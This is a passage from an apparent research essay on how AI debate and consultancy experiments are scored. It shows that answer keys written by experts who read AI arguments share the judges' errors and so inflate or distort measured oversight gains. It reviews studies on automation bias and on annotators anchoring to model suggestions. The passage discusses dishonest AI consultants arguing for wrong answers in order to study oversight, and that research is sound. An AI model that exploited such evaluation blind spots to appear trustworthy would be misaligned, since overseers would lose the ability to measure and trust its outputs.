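The useless protocol appears to raise accuracy by 10 points, or by 12.5 after correction. Even the harmful protocol, which lowers judges' accuracy by 10 points, seems to help slightly. Collecting more questions would only make these false conclusions look more certain.

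A covariance of 0.05 requires strong effects. For example, it would arise if one transcript in five were misleading, the key writers were right on every sound transcript and half of the misleading ones, and the judges were right on 82.5% of the sound transcripts and 20% of the misleading ones. With the milder effects that give *c* = 0.02, the useless protocol would still appear to gain four points, or five after correction.

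Diagnostic researchers have found the same vulnerability when comparing two new tests. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard often caused only limited bias in the difference between the tests' accuracies. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference standard's errors and the other test's were not. A study creates the same imbalance if it scores assisted and unaided judges against an answer key whose writers read the AI arguments shown to the assisted judges.

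For two protocols scored against the same key, the difference in raw scores is

*A*₁ − *A*₂ = (2*e* − 1)(*j*₁ − *j*₂) + 2(*c*₁ − *c*₂).

If two groups of judges have the same covariance, it cancels when one group's score is subtracted from the other's. The raw difference then has the right sign but is too small, and the correction restores its true size. Suppose the groups have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, and *c* is 0.02 for both. Their raw scores are 0.78 and 0.70, which differ by 8 points, and their corrected scores are 0.85 and 0.75. Each corrected score is 5 points too high, but the 10-point difference between them is right. Hard questions may contribute a similar covariance to both groups, and that part would then cancel too.

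Even when both groups read the same transcripts, their covariances may differ, because a protocol may change how judges respond to the transcripts. In the earlier example that gave *c* = 0.02, the judges were right on 40% of misleading transcripts. If training them to spot bad arguments raises this figure to 60%, their true accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84, but *c* falls to 0.012 because they share fewer errors with the key writer. The raw score then rises only from 0.78 to 0.796, and the corrected score rises from 0.85 to 0.87, which is only half the gain in true accuracy.

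This happens because the judges improved on the questions where the key is least reliable. When a judge resists a misleading argument that fooled the key writer, the scoring counts the judge's right answer as an error. The judges' progress on misleading transcripts would leave their score unchanged if the key writers were right on only half of those transcripts, and would lower it if the key writers were right on fewer. A key written from misleading arguments therefore gives judges too little credit for learning to resist them, which is one of the main things an oversight protocol should achieve.

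Unequal covariances can also reverse the measured ranking of debate and consultancy. The less accurate protocol scores higher when its covariance exceeds the other's by more than (2*e* − 1)/2 times the true difference in accuracy. With a 90% accurate key (*e* = 0.9), a true lead of three percentage points disappears from the measured scores when the less accurate protocol's covariance is 0.012 larger.

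Suppose that debate judges are right 78% of the time and consultancy judges 75%, and that the key writers read the consultancies but not the debates. Half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. The consultancy judges are right 95% of the time with honest consultants and 55% with dishonest ones, while the key writers are right 98% and 82% of the time. The covariance for consultancy is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.16 = 0.016. If the covariance for debate is zero, consultancy gets a raw score of 0.732 and debate 0.724. Correction changes these to 0.79 and 0.78, so consultancy still appears better. If the key writers had read the debates instead, any positive covariance would have exaggerated debate's lead.

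## Who reads the AI's arguments in actual experiments

In the best-known debate experiments, the answer keys were written before the debates or come from automatic checks, so a misleading argument could not have affected them. Key writers more often see AI arguments when experts build or repair a key with help from AI. Of nine experiments in which people or weaker models made judgements with AI help, seven kept AI arguments away from the key. Nine experiments are too few to establish a general rate, but the two exceptions both date from 2026 and come from outside the debate literature.

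Experimenters obtain their keys in four ways:

- They use a key that someone fixed before any transcript existed.
- They ask blind experts to write one later.
- They ask experts to validate or adjudicate the key after reading AI output.
- They revise an existing key where AI output disagrees with it.

### Keys fixed before the debates

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used QuALITY, the same reading dataset as Michael and colleagues. To make the dataset's answer key, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 freelance writers, who wrote ten questions about each passage they read. Three to five other people then read the whole passage without a time limit and answered the questions. The key records the majority answer, which differed from the writer's own on about 4% of questions. As a check, three new readers answered a sample of 367 questions, and their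 majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of the sample and on 89.1% of the hard questions in it. No AI system argued for an answer at any stage.

Michael and colleagues ran their debates in 2023, with 19 people taking turns as debaters and judges. The judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, the judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that was not significant.

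In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, GPT-4-Turbo drafted 16 versions of each argument and a second model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while model judges were right 76% and 54% of the time. Without any arguments, human judges were right 60% of the time and model judges 48%.

Debate's lead in these results cannot come from transcripts that misled both the judge and the writer of the answer key. Other shared errors are still possible. Michael and colleagues showed everyone the answer from the key after each debate, which could gradually teach judges to repeat the question writers' mistakes. A model judge might also have seen the dataset's answers in training, but the 48% score without arguments is close to chance, which suggests that the models had not memorised this key.

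Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, covering reading, science, mathematics, logic and images, and scored the judges against the datasets' existing labels. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the source text, but the results of that comparison were mixed elsewhere. Memorised answers are harder to rule out here, because a model that does well alone on a science question may have learned the science rather than memorised the answer.

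In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, with GPT-4o acting as a debater or a consultant. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The correct answers came from CheckCOVID, a dataset whose labels experts had already checked against journal articles.

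GPT-4o did help prepare that experiment by screening the claims, from which the researchers then chose 121 by hand. The screening didn't change any labels, but it could have affected which label errors remained. One criterion was whether reliable sources could verify the claim, and GPT-4o could have applied it by rejecting claims whose labels it judged wrong. If so, the wrong labels that remained would mostly be ones it judged correct, and it might then argue for them persuasively. The other criteria, such as realism and the absence of stylistic clues, are less likely to have had this effect.

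*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate as a way to label answers for training. One model writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge is scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two.

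Nobody had to read the solutions to write this answer key. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and a puzzle solution must match a hidden grid exactly. But language models generated the tests for the programs. If the test-writing model and the judge overlook the same unusual input, a faulty program will pass the tests and the judge will accept it. That shared error would come from similar training, because the test-writing model never saw the debate.

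One study came close to having experts check its answer key after reading the AI's answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 people to research 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban after seeing GPT-4's answers. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up, but these did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. The law and surgery questions came from textbooks, and experts confirmed that each still had a clear answer after the team reworded it. Experts later read GPT-4's wrong answers to 12 of the questions, but only to rate its research suggestions. If they had revised the answer key then, they could have changed it only for questions where GPT-4 disagreed with it.

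### Keys written by separate raters

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the answer key. The participants came from a different pool than these raters, as did the people who wrote examples to train the AI fact-checker.

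The AI fact-checker matched the answer key on 87.7% of sentences, and unassisted participants matched it on 75.1%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people, who could see the evidence it had found but not its verdict, decided the rest.

The key raters in this study still read AI-written text, because they saw the chatbot's full answer around each sentence. No labelling procedure can hide what people are supposed to judge. A fluent answer might convince both participants and key raters that a false sentence is true, but much of this effect, like that of question difficulty, should cancel when the researchers compare assisted with unassisted participants.

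*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether reported software flaws matched known vulnerabilities. To check the judge, two doctoral students in security labelled 50 reports without seeing its decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. In both disagreements, the judge had wrongly rejected a match. The researchers then reviewed every match the judge had accepted in the full evaluation and found one mistake. This second check was not blind, and it could not detect wrongly rejected matches because it covered only accepted ones.

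A blind check can also test an existing answer key. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models choose as a particular character would, three experts answered 176 questions without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert, who could see the key, upheld it on all 19. The blind majority had already chosen the keyed answer on those questions, so showing the fourth expert the key did not change the outcome.

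### Several judges reading one transcript

An independent key does not make the judges independent of each other. In the running example, two judges would both be wrong on 40 questions in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but on 80 if they read the same transcripts, even with a perfect key.

When several judges read the same transcript, counting their verdicts as independent makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose five judges read each of 100 transcripts, and the correlation between two judges' errors on the same transcript is 0.25. Their 500 verdicts are then worth only about 250 independent ones. Adding judges who read the same transcripts also doesn't provide the independent third rater that a basic latent class model needs.

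Judges can also make the same errors without reading a transcript. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence from unassisted participants, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. If five participants with 75.1% accuracy had made independent errors on equally hard sentences, their majority would have been right about 90% of the time. Hard sentences probably explain much of the gap, and errors in the answer key may explain some of it.

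The choice of judges can also make their errors more correlated. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* started with 30 human judges and kept 21, partly based on how well they agreed with each other. This avoided using the answer key to select them, but it may have favoured people who make the same mistakes.

### Experts who review the AI's decisions

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested an AI system that extracts information from clinical trial plans, such as who can take part and which side effects to report. A human annotator, GPT-4o and Claude 3 each extracted the information from 23 plans. GPT-5 then read the original document and the three versions, without being told which was which. It chose one or wrote its own, and gave a reason and a confidence score.

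Two experts reviewed a small share of GPT-5's decisions. They split the 40 in which it was least confident and confirmed 35. Both also reviewed 24 decisions chosen at random and confirmed all of them. The researchers conclude that their key is about as accurate as one written by hand under double-blind conditions.

The review cannot support that conclusion. If the key were wrong on one item in ten, experts who caught every mistake would still have confirmed 24 out of 24 about 8% of the time. The experts were also reviewing GPT-5's answers, so their agreement partly depends on how readily they accept a plausible answer. In a blind comparison, they would have extracted the information themselves before seeing those answers.

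The team used this key to score 13 clinical research coordinators, who worked both without AI help and with it, starting from a spreadsheet that a system based on GPT-4o mini had filled in. They scored higher with help in five of the six categories of information. The gain was largest for side effects, where the average score rose from 46% to 76%.

As in the imbalance described earlier, only the assisted group is likely to share errors with the key. The coordinators and the key's reviewers read different AI outputs, but these came from related models, which may omit or misread the same details. The key was also more detailed than human annotations usually are, and answers scored higher when they recovered more of it, which favours anyone who starts from a long AI-generated answer.

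Some of the improvement was surely real. Without help, coordinators left difficult fields blank and mistyped a trial's registration number, and any good key would count those as errors. But the measured gain also includes credit for any errors the assisted answers share with the key, and the scores cannot separate that credit from real improvement. Babaeipour and colleagues acknowledge that their method may inherit the models' biases. The other exposed key is in *EduPanel* (2026), where a researcher settled the ratings of teaching videos after reading an AI system's comments.

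Researchers also review AI decisions when they check an automated grader. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports that people compared 272 automated verdicts with the graded material and confirmed 261 (96%). The code-auditing study also reported 96% agreement, but its annotators had not seen the judge's decisions. If the people who checked the 272 verdicts could see them, as the description suggests, their 96% is weaker evidence, because it measures how often they accepted a verdict rather than how often they reached the same one independently.

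### Keys revised after AI objections

AI systems can find errors in answer keys. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a language model reads a question, its official answer and several models' responses, and decides whether the question is valid. Human experts then review its decisions. In a trial on 100 school mathematics problems, people found about 30 invalid, and 98% of the problems the model flagged were among them. Nearly all of these had faults in the automated grading, and only about one had a wrong answer in the key.

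*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes how a team revised MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. An automated audit flagged labels that looked wrong, and physicians agreed with it in all seven cases they reviewed. The team then recalculated labels on a larger scale and had physicians adjudicate. The seven agreements are encouraging but prove little, because they would occur about 6% of the time even if a third of the flagged labels were correct, and because the physicians knew what the audit had objected to.

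A stronger test compares the AI's objections with corrections that experts made without it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) did this for 17 tasks in which experts had corrected 24 separate problems. At least one model identified 23 of them at least in part. This shows that AI audits can find real errors, but not how many of their other objections are false.

Rechecking only the disagreements creates the incorporation bias described earlier, even when the experts are perfect. The usual judge and key, with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90 and independent errors, disagree on 260 of 1,000 questions. If perfect experts recheck those 260, they fix 80 errors in the key, but they never see the 20 questions on which the judge and the key are both wrong.

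The key is now 98% accurate, but the judge shares every remaining error. The judge's raw score rises from 0.74 to 0.82, which the usual correction raises to 0.83. The raw score is now closer to the truth, but it is too high instead of too low. If the experts also accept a tenth of the judge's 180 wrong objections, the raw score rises further, to 0.838. A different model's objections would cause less bias if its errors were unrelated to the judge's.

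People who read transcripts for other reasons also find errors in answer keys. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts annotated AI solutions to science problems and found that about 3% of the sampled problems had wrong reference answers or were impossible to solve. In two cases, the flawed problem had led an AI auditor to wrongly flag a model's reasoning as suspicious.

Michael and colleagues also looked for bad questions in their transcripts, but they classified errors only in sessions where the judge had disagreed with the answer key, so this analysis missed any error that the judge and the key shared. The debaters rated the key in the other sessions as well, but only after arguing the case and seeing the marked answer. The team left the key unchanged, so neither check affected the judges' scores.

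### Why exposed keys are likely to become more common

The older debate experiments had some protection against correlated errors, because an experimenter who makes a consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time must already know which answer is wrong. But when an AI writes its own answer, nobody can mark it until it exists. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* could use automatic checks, but it gives creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as examples of work that is harder to check this way. Experts have to mark such work themselves, and they may want to read the AI's reasoning or another model's critique before they do.

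Cost is another reason to let experts read the AI's arguments. Babaeipour and colleagues argue that a few experts cannot extract every relevant detail from such long documents, and that hiring many more would be impractical. When a task is too large for unaided experts, an answer key written by experts who haven't seen the AI's arguments may be less accurate than one written by experts who have.

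AI objections also become more worth reading as AI systems improve. Suppose a model is 98% accurate, the answer key is 97% accurate and their errors are independent. The key is then wrong in about 60% of their disagreements. If a team kept its experts blind by ignoring the model's objections, it would leave many fixable errors in the key.

Experts may eventually be unable to write an answer key without AI help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* opens by warning that there will be no ground truth to rely on once models surpass expert knowledge. Researchers could still ask experts to write the key with AI help, but its value would depend on how often the AI corrects the experts and how often it misleads them.

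## Evidence that AI suggestions move the key as well as the overseer

*EduPanel*, a study of teaching videos, compared the same AI output with an answer key exposed to the AI's commentary and with blind keys. The difference gives some idea of how far AI commentary can move a key. The AI system scores each video from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives written reasons. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten criteria without seeing the system's output, then saw its scores and reasons and could revise their own. One researcher settled the exposed key after reading the experts' blind scores, their discussion and the AI's commentary.

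The team also made a key without AI input. For each rating, they dropped the highest and lowest of the 12 blind scores and averaged the rest. They then ran the same system on a different language model, whose commentary played no part in either key. The table gives the average distance, in points, between each version's scores and each key.

| Version of the AI system | Key settled after reading AI commentary | Average of blind experts |
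|---|---|---|
| Gemini (wrote the commentary) | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT (commentary not used) | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The two versions are about equally accurate when measured against the blind experts, but the Gemini version's error is little more than half the GPT version's when measured against the exposed key. Switching from the blind experts to the exposed key lowered the Gemini version's error by 0.30 points and raised the GPT version's by 0.13. If the researcher had only removed random noise from the experts' scores, both errors should have fallen. The difference suggests that the key moved towards the system whose commentary the researcher had read.

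Some of that fall may come from averaging. An average of ten scores rarely reaches 1 or 5, whereas the Gemini version used the whole scale, so any averaged key would put it at a disadvantage. The researcher also did not simply copy the AI, since the exposed key differs from the Gemini version's scores on 47% of the 120 ratings, and by two points or more on 8%.

The choice of key also changed how much the AI seemed to help the experts. The team had altered some of the scores it showed the experts to test whether they would notice errors. On the 86 unaltered ratings, the experts' average error against the exposed key fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after they saw the AI's output, a benefit of 0.14. Against four keys made only from blind scores, the benefit was between 0.05 and 0.10. Keeping the commentary out of the key therefore removed about 30% to 65% of the measured benefit.

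The blind keys are also biased, but in the opposite direction. The team compared each expert's blind score with an average that included that score, so an expert who revised a score could seem to get worse even when the revision was an improvement. The true benefit could therefore be larger than 0.10. It could also be smaller, because practice alone might have improved the second round, and no group scored the videos twice without AI help to check for this.

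### Did the commentary correct the key or mislead it?

The exposed key may have moved towards the AI because the AI was right. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, places DNA copying in a stage called prophase I, but cells copy their DNA earlier, before division begins. All 12 blind experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system caught the mistake, but a key made from the blind scores would count this against the system.

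The researchers found 16 ratings where the exposed key differed from the experts' average by at least 0.8 points in the direction of a judgement that the AI had supported with evidence. They treat 16 as an upper limit on the number of such corrections, because the experts may have disagreed among themselves in some cases.

If the key had changed only through corrections like this, the GPT version should also have gained wherever it detected the same mistakes. But it received only sampled frames from each video and may have missed some of those mistakes. With one adjudicator and 12 videos, the study cannot show how much of the change in the key was correction and how much was error.

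*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), an older study of grammar, came closer to an answer by having people compare the keys without knowing how each was made. The keys were for parsers, programs that mark how the words of a sentence depend on one another. Researchers at the time often made such keys by correcting a parser's output.

Berzak and colleagues randomly assigned roles to five trained students for each of 360 sentences from English learners' essays. One student analysed the sentence from scratch, and another corrected that analysis. Two more corrected the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG. The correctors did not know whether they were correcting a person or a program. This produced three keys, and the table shows the percentage of words on which each parser matched each key.

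| Key made by correcting | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers did equally well on the human key. A parser scored an average of 6.3 points higher on a key made from its own output than on the human key, and 2.5 points higher on a key made from its rival's output. The 2.5 points reflect choices that both parsers tend to make and that correctors approved whichever output they saw. The remaining 3.9 points depend on which parser's output the corrector saw. In this experiment, giving the corrector a different program's output would have removed about three-fifths of the inflation.

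The fifth student ranked the keys wherever they disagreed. When a corrector had approved an analysis that only one parser produced, the student preferred the human key 74% to 85% of the time, depending on the type of annotation. When both parsers had produced the approved analysis, the student preferred the human key only 52% to 58% of the time. Text-specific influence thus mostly added errors to the key, while shared influence did little clear harm, perhaps because two parsers that agree are often right.

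These parsers got nearly one word in five wrong when scored against the human key, so the balance between errors and corrections may be quite different for current language models. The more lasting finding is that trained annotators left in parser errors they would probably not have made themselves.

### Annotators who see a model's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found a larger effect with language models. In a preregistered experiment, 410 paid online workers labelled excerpts from recorded conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines, and 20 possible themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme entered the key if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

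Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against these keys using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds themes the key lacks or misses themes the key contains. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided key and 0.79 against the key from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The models' labels were identical in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from the change of key.

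Of the themes GPT-4 suggested, 40% appeared in the unaided key and 81% to 87% in the assisted keys. One of the three displays labeled the suggestions as coming from an AI, but this did not prevent the effect. The change could also alter a study's conclusions about the conversations. The unaided key had four excerpts marked as people basing their vaccine decisions on data, while one of the assisted keys had 19.

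GPT-4's labels agreed better with Llama's labels than with the unaided key. Llama's F1 is 0.62 when scored against GPT-4's labels. Llama would therefore probably have scored higher against a key written with GPT-4's suggestions, much as each parser scored higher against a key written with the other parser's suggestions.

This experiment shows that AI suggestions change the key, but not that they make it worse, because the themes are open to interpretation. The annotators were also not experts, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less influenced by the suggestions.

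Reviewers may let errors through because correcting them takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with checkable answers. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. An expert who has to justify every departure from an AI's answer may be under similar pressure to accept it.

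### The same wrong advice for novices and experts

When AI output influences an answer key, the key and a judge share errors only if the same output also misleads the judge. Medical experiments test something close to this by giving the same AI advice to clinicians with different amounts of experience.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated mammograms far less accurately when the suggestion was wrong.

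In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a commercial system that looks for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. Nine readers examined 20 scans twice, once with the system's help and once without, at least four weeks apart. The system raised false alarms on ten of the scans. Kim and colleagues compared how often readers were certain that the flagged spot was healthy when they could see the alarm and when they could not.

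| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Healthy vessel rated certainly clear, no AI | Healthy vessel rated certainly clear, false alarm shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the mammogram study, accuracy was 60 points lower with wrong suggestions for the least experienced radiologists and 37 points lower for the most experienced. Suppose that the least experienced radiologists are the judges, the most experienced are the key writers, and a wrong suggestion is a misleading transcript. Three suggestions in ten were wrong, so the earlier formula gives

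*c* = 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.60 × 0.37 ≈ 0.046.

This is close to the covariance of 0.05 that made a useless protocol appear to raise accuracy by 10 points. If only one AI suggestion in twenty were wrong and readers responded in the same way, *c* would fall to about 0.01.

There are several reasons not to apply the 0.046 figure to debates. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated and that its opening run of correct answers served to build trust. The wrong and right suggestions also appeared with different mammograms, so harder images may explain part of the gap. Because the scale has more than two ratings, two radiologists can both be wrong without agreeing.

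The aneurysm study avoids the problem of harder images because each reader saw the same scan both ways. False alarms strongly affected the least experienced readers and did not affect the most experienced. Correct alarms raised the share of real aneurysms found from 69% to 100% among the least experienced readers, but only from 94% to 97% among the most experienced. If key writers resemble the most experienced readers, *c* is close to zero.

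But each group in the aneurysm study had only three readers, who together made 30 ratings of false alarms. Some of the novices' ratings also shifted from "certainly" to "likely" healthy, which is not a wrong diagnosis. The two studies' results may differ because a specialist can check a flagged vessel directly on the scan, whereas how suspicious a mammogram looks is more a matter of degree.

Other research does not settle how well expertise protects people from being swayed by AI suggestions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Even so, in about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct assessment. On average, the AI's estimate had almost as much weight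 in the final answer as the expert's own first estimate.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials, while the general public did so in 9.0%. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. The effect depended on whether the clinicians had finished their training.

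The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found mixed results in ten studies of how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts two examples. In one, sizeable groups of both radiologists and less specialised doctors repeatedly followed wrong advice. In the other, 223 dermatologists relied little on the AI.

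Nearly all of this advice was a label, a number or a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which the advice was closer to a debate transcript, which is an argument in prose. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for one of the two groups. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the advice, and those given the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

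Trained professionals can therefore be misled by fluent text as well as by labels. But the trial did not include novices who read the same advice, so it gives only one of the two accuracy differences needed for *c*. The advice was also one-sided, as in consultancy, and an opposing debater might have pointed out the errors.

### A result that changed with the key for another reason

The measured benefit of AI help can shrink when answers are scored against a new key, even if the old key did not share the AI's errors. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 secondary-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without AI help, in sessions 28 days apart. The AI had learned from other X-rays in the public collection that supplied the answer key. Baltay and colleagues worried that the AI had picked up the collection's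 labelling errors, so that students who followed it would get credit for wrong answers.

AI help raised the students' accuracy, as measured against the collection's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3%, a significant gain. One radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays again without seeing the original labels or the AI's predictions. They judged 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI help, which was not significant in the main analysis.

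This resembles the change in *EduPanel*, but shared errors do not explain it. When Baltay and colleagues scored the same 27 X-rays with the original labels, the gain was again small and not significant. Most of the original benefit had come from the ambiguous images, where seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 7.7 points under the original labels, compared with 2.5 points on the rest. The benefit was also not significant when they kept all 50 images and counted the ambiguous ones as either all healthy or all arthritic.

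They then looked directly for a shared bias. The new panel disagreed with the original label on 28 images, and the AI agreed with the original label on 17 of those (61%). On the other 22 images, the AI agreed with the original label 82% of the time. If the AI had learned the collection's mistakes, it should have agreed with the disputed labels more often than it did.

The test is limited because the researchers chose images that gave the AI a fixed mix of errors. The panel's members also often disagreed before discussing the images, so their key is not clearly better than the original. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the result depends on the choice between two expert keys.

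The smaller benefit under *EduPanel*'s blind keys is therefore weak evidence of shared errors by itself. The comparison between its Gemini and GPT versions is stronger evidence, because both were scored against the same two keys and only one gained from the exposed key.

### Agreement among readers of the same text

In *EduPanel*, agreement between experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's output, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers treat this as independent evidence that the system helps experts reach more consistent judgements, because the measure needs no answer key. But agreement would also rise if the output led several experts into the same mistake. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality for this reason when annotators have seen the same suggestions.

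Schroeder and colleagues observed a larger rise in agreement. All five annotators independently chose 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes when they worked unaided, and 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. A research team that used agreement to check its key would take the higher figure as a sign of quality.

Agreement among judges of debates is harder to interpret. Carro and colleagues tested 507 human judges in all. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve with consultancy. When the team combined judges into groups, the accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards, and that of votes weighted by the judges' confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

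After the debates, the individual judges in these votes were right about 61% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of three such judges would be right about 67% of the time. The simple vote was right less often, at 62.5%, as we would expect if the judges shared errors. But the percentages imply only about 72 groups, and a gap of four or five points could easily be chance in a sample that small.

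The agreement among Carro and colleagues' AI judges had little to do with the debates. In panels of three copies of one model, judges prompted with a true general belief were right 97.1% of the time after the debate, compared with 3.9% for those prompted with a false one. Two copies with the same belief would therefore nearly always agree, whichever debate they read.

Discussion was another source of agreement. When the AI judges deliberated without having to reach a consensus, those in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and those in the majority 8.2%. The researchers also treated human judges who had talked in the same room as dependent in their statistical tests. A team that lets its key writers confer with each other or with the judges would create this kind of dependence.

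*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), an audit of AI juries, measured the correlation between a model's errors when it judges the same comparison repeatedly. Each model was asked several times which of two answers to an instruction was better, with some randomness in its output. On 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Five votes contain about as much information as a single vote at a correlation of 0.95, and as about 1.3 independent votes at 0.68.

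The shared text is only one possible cause of these correlations, because the repeated judgements also came from the same model with the same prompt, and some comparisons are harder than others. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so using one model does not fully explain the correlations. To isolate the effect of the text, Yang and colleagues would have had to change what the judge read while keeping the question and the judge the same.

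### From separate effects to a measured covariance

Berzak et al. and Schroeder et al. show that people who write a key from an AI's output shift the key towards that output. Results from Dratsch et al. suggest that the same wrong suggestion can mislead both novices and experts, although specialists in the study by Kim et al. resisted false alarms that affected novices. None of these experiments used debates, and none had a judge and a key's writer read the same AI argument and then scored the judge against that key.

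*EduPanel* comes closest to that arrangement because its experts and its adjudicator saw the same system's commentary. But to measure *c*, we have to count how often both are wrong on the same question, which requires a trustworthy answer that neither influenced. *EduPanel* has only the exposed key and averages of the experts' own blind scores, and all 12 experts can miss the same mistake, as the meiosis example shows.

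No published experiment appears to have measured *c* directly for debate transcripts. The value of 0.046 from the mammogram study was calculated from average accuracies, not measured directly, so it leaves out any tendency for some wrong suggestions to fool both groups while others fool neither. An experiment could capture that tendency by varying which transcript the readers see and recording both readers' answers to each question.

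## Latent class models that allow for dependence

Hui and Walter's latent class model multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is a mistake when the raters have read the same transcript. Medical statisticians have since developed several models that drop this step, some by adding a term for the dependence and others by adding a second unobserved variable that causes it. The dependence they had in mind came from patients whose disease is unusually easy to detect, or from tests that work in similar ways, so a model that suits a set of blood tests may still be a poor fit for ratings of a shared transcript.

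### A random effect shared by all raters

Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996), in *Random Effects Models in Latent Class Analysis for Evaluating Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, gave each patient an unobserved number that affects the result of every test. With questions in place of patients, the probability that a rater answers "positive", meaning that the rater chooses the first answer, is

P(positive) = Φ(*a* + *b* × *s*).

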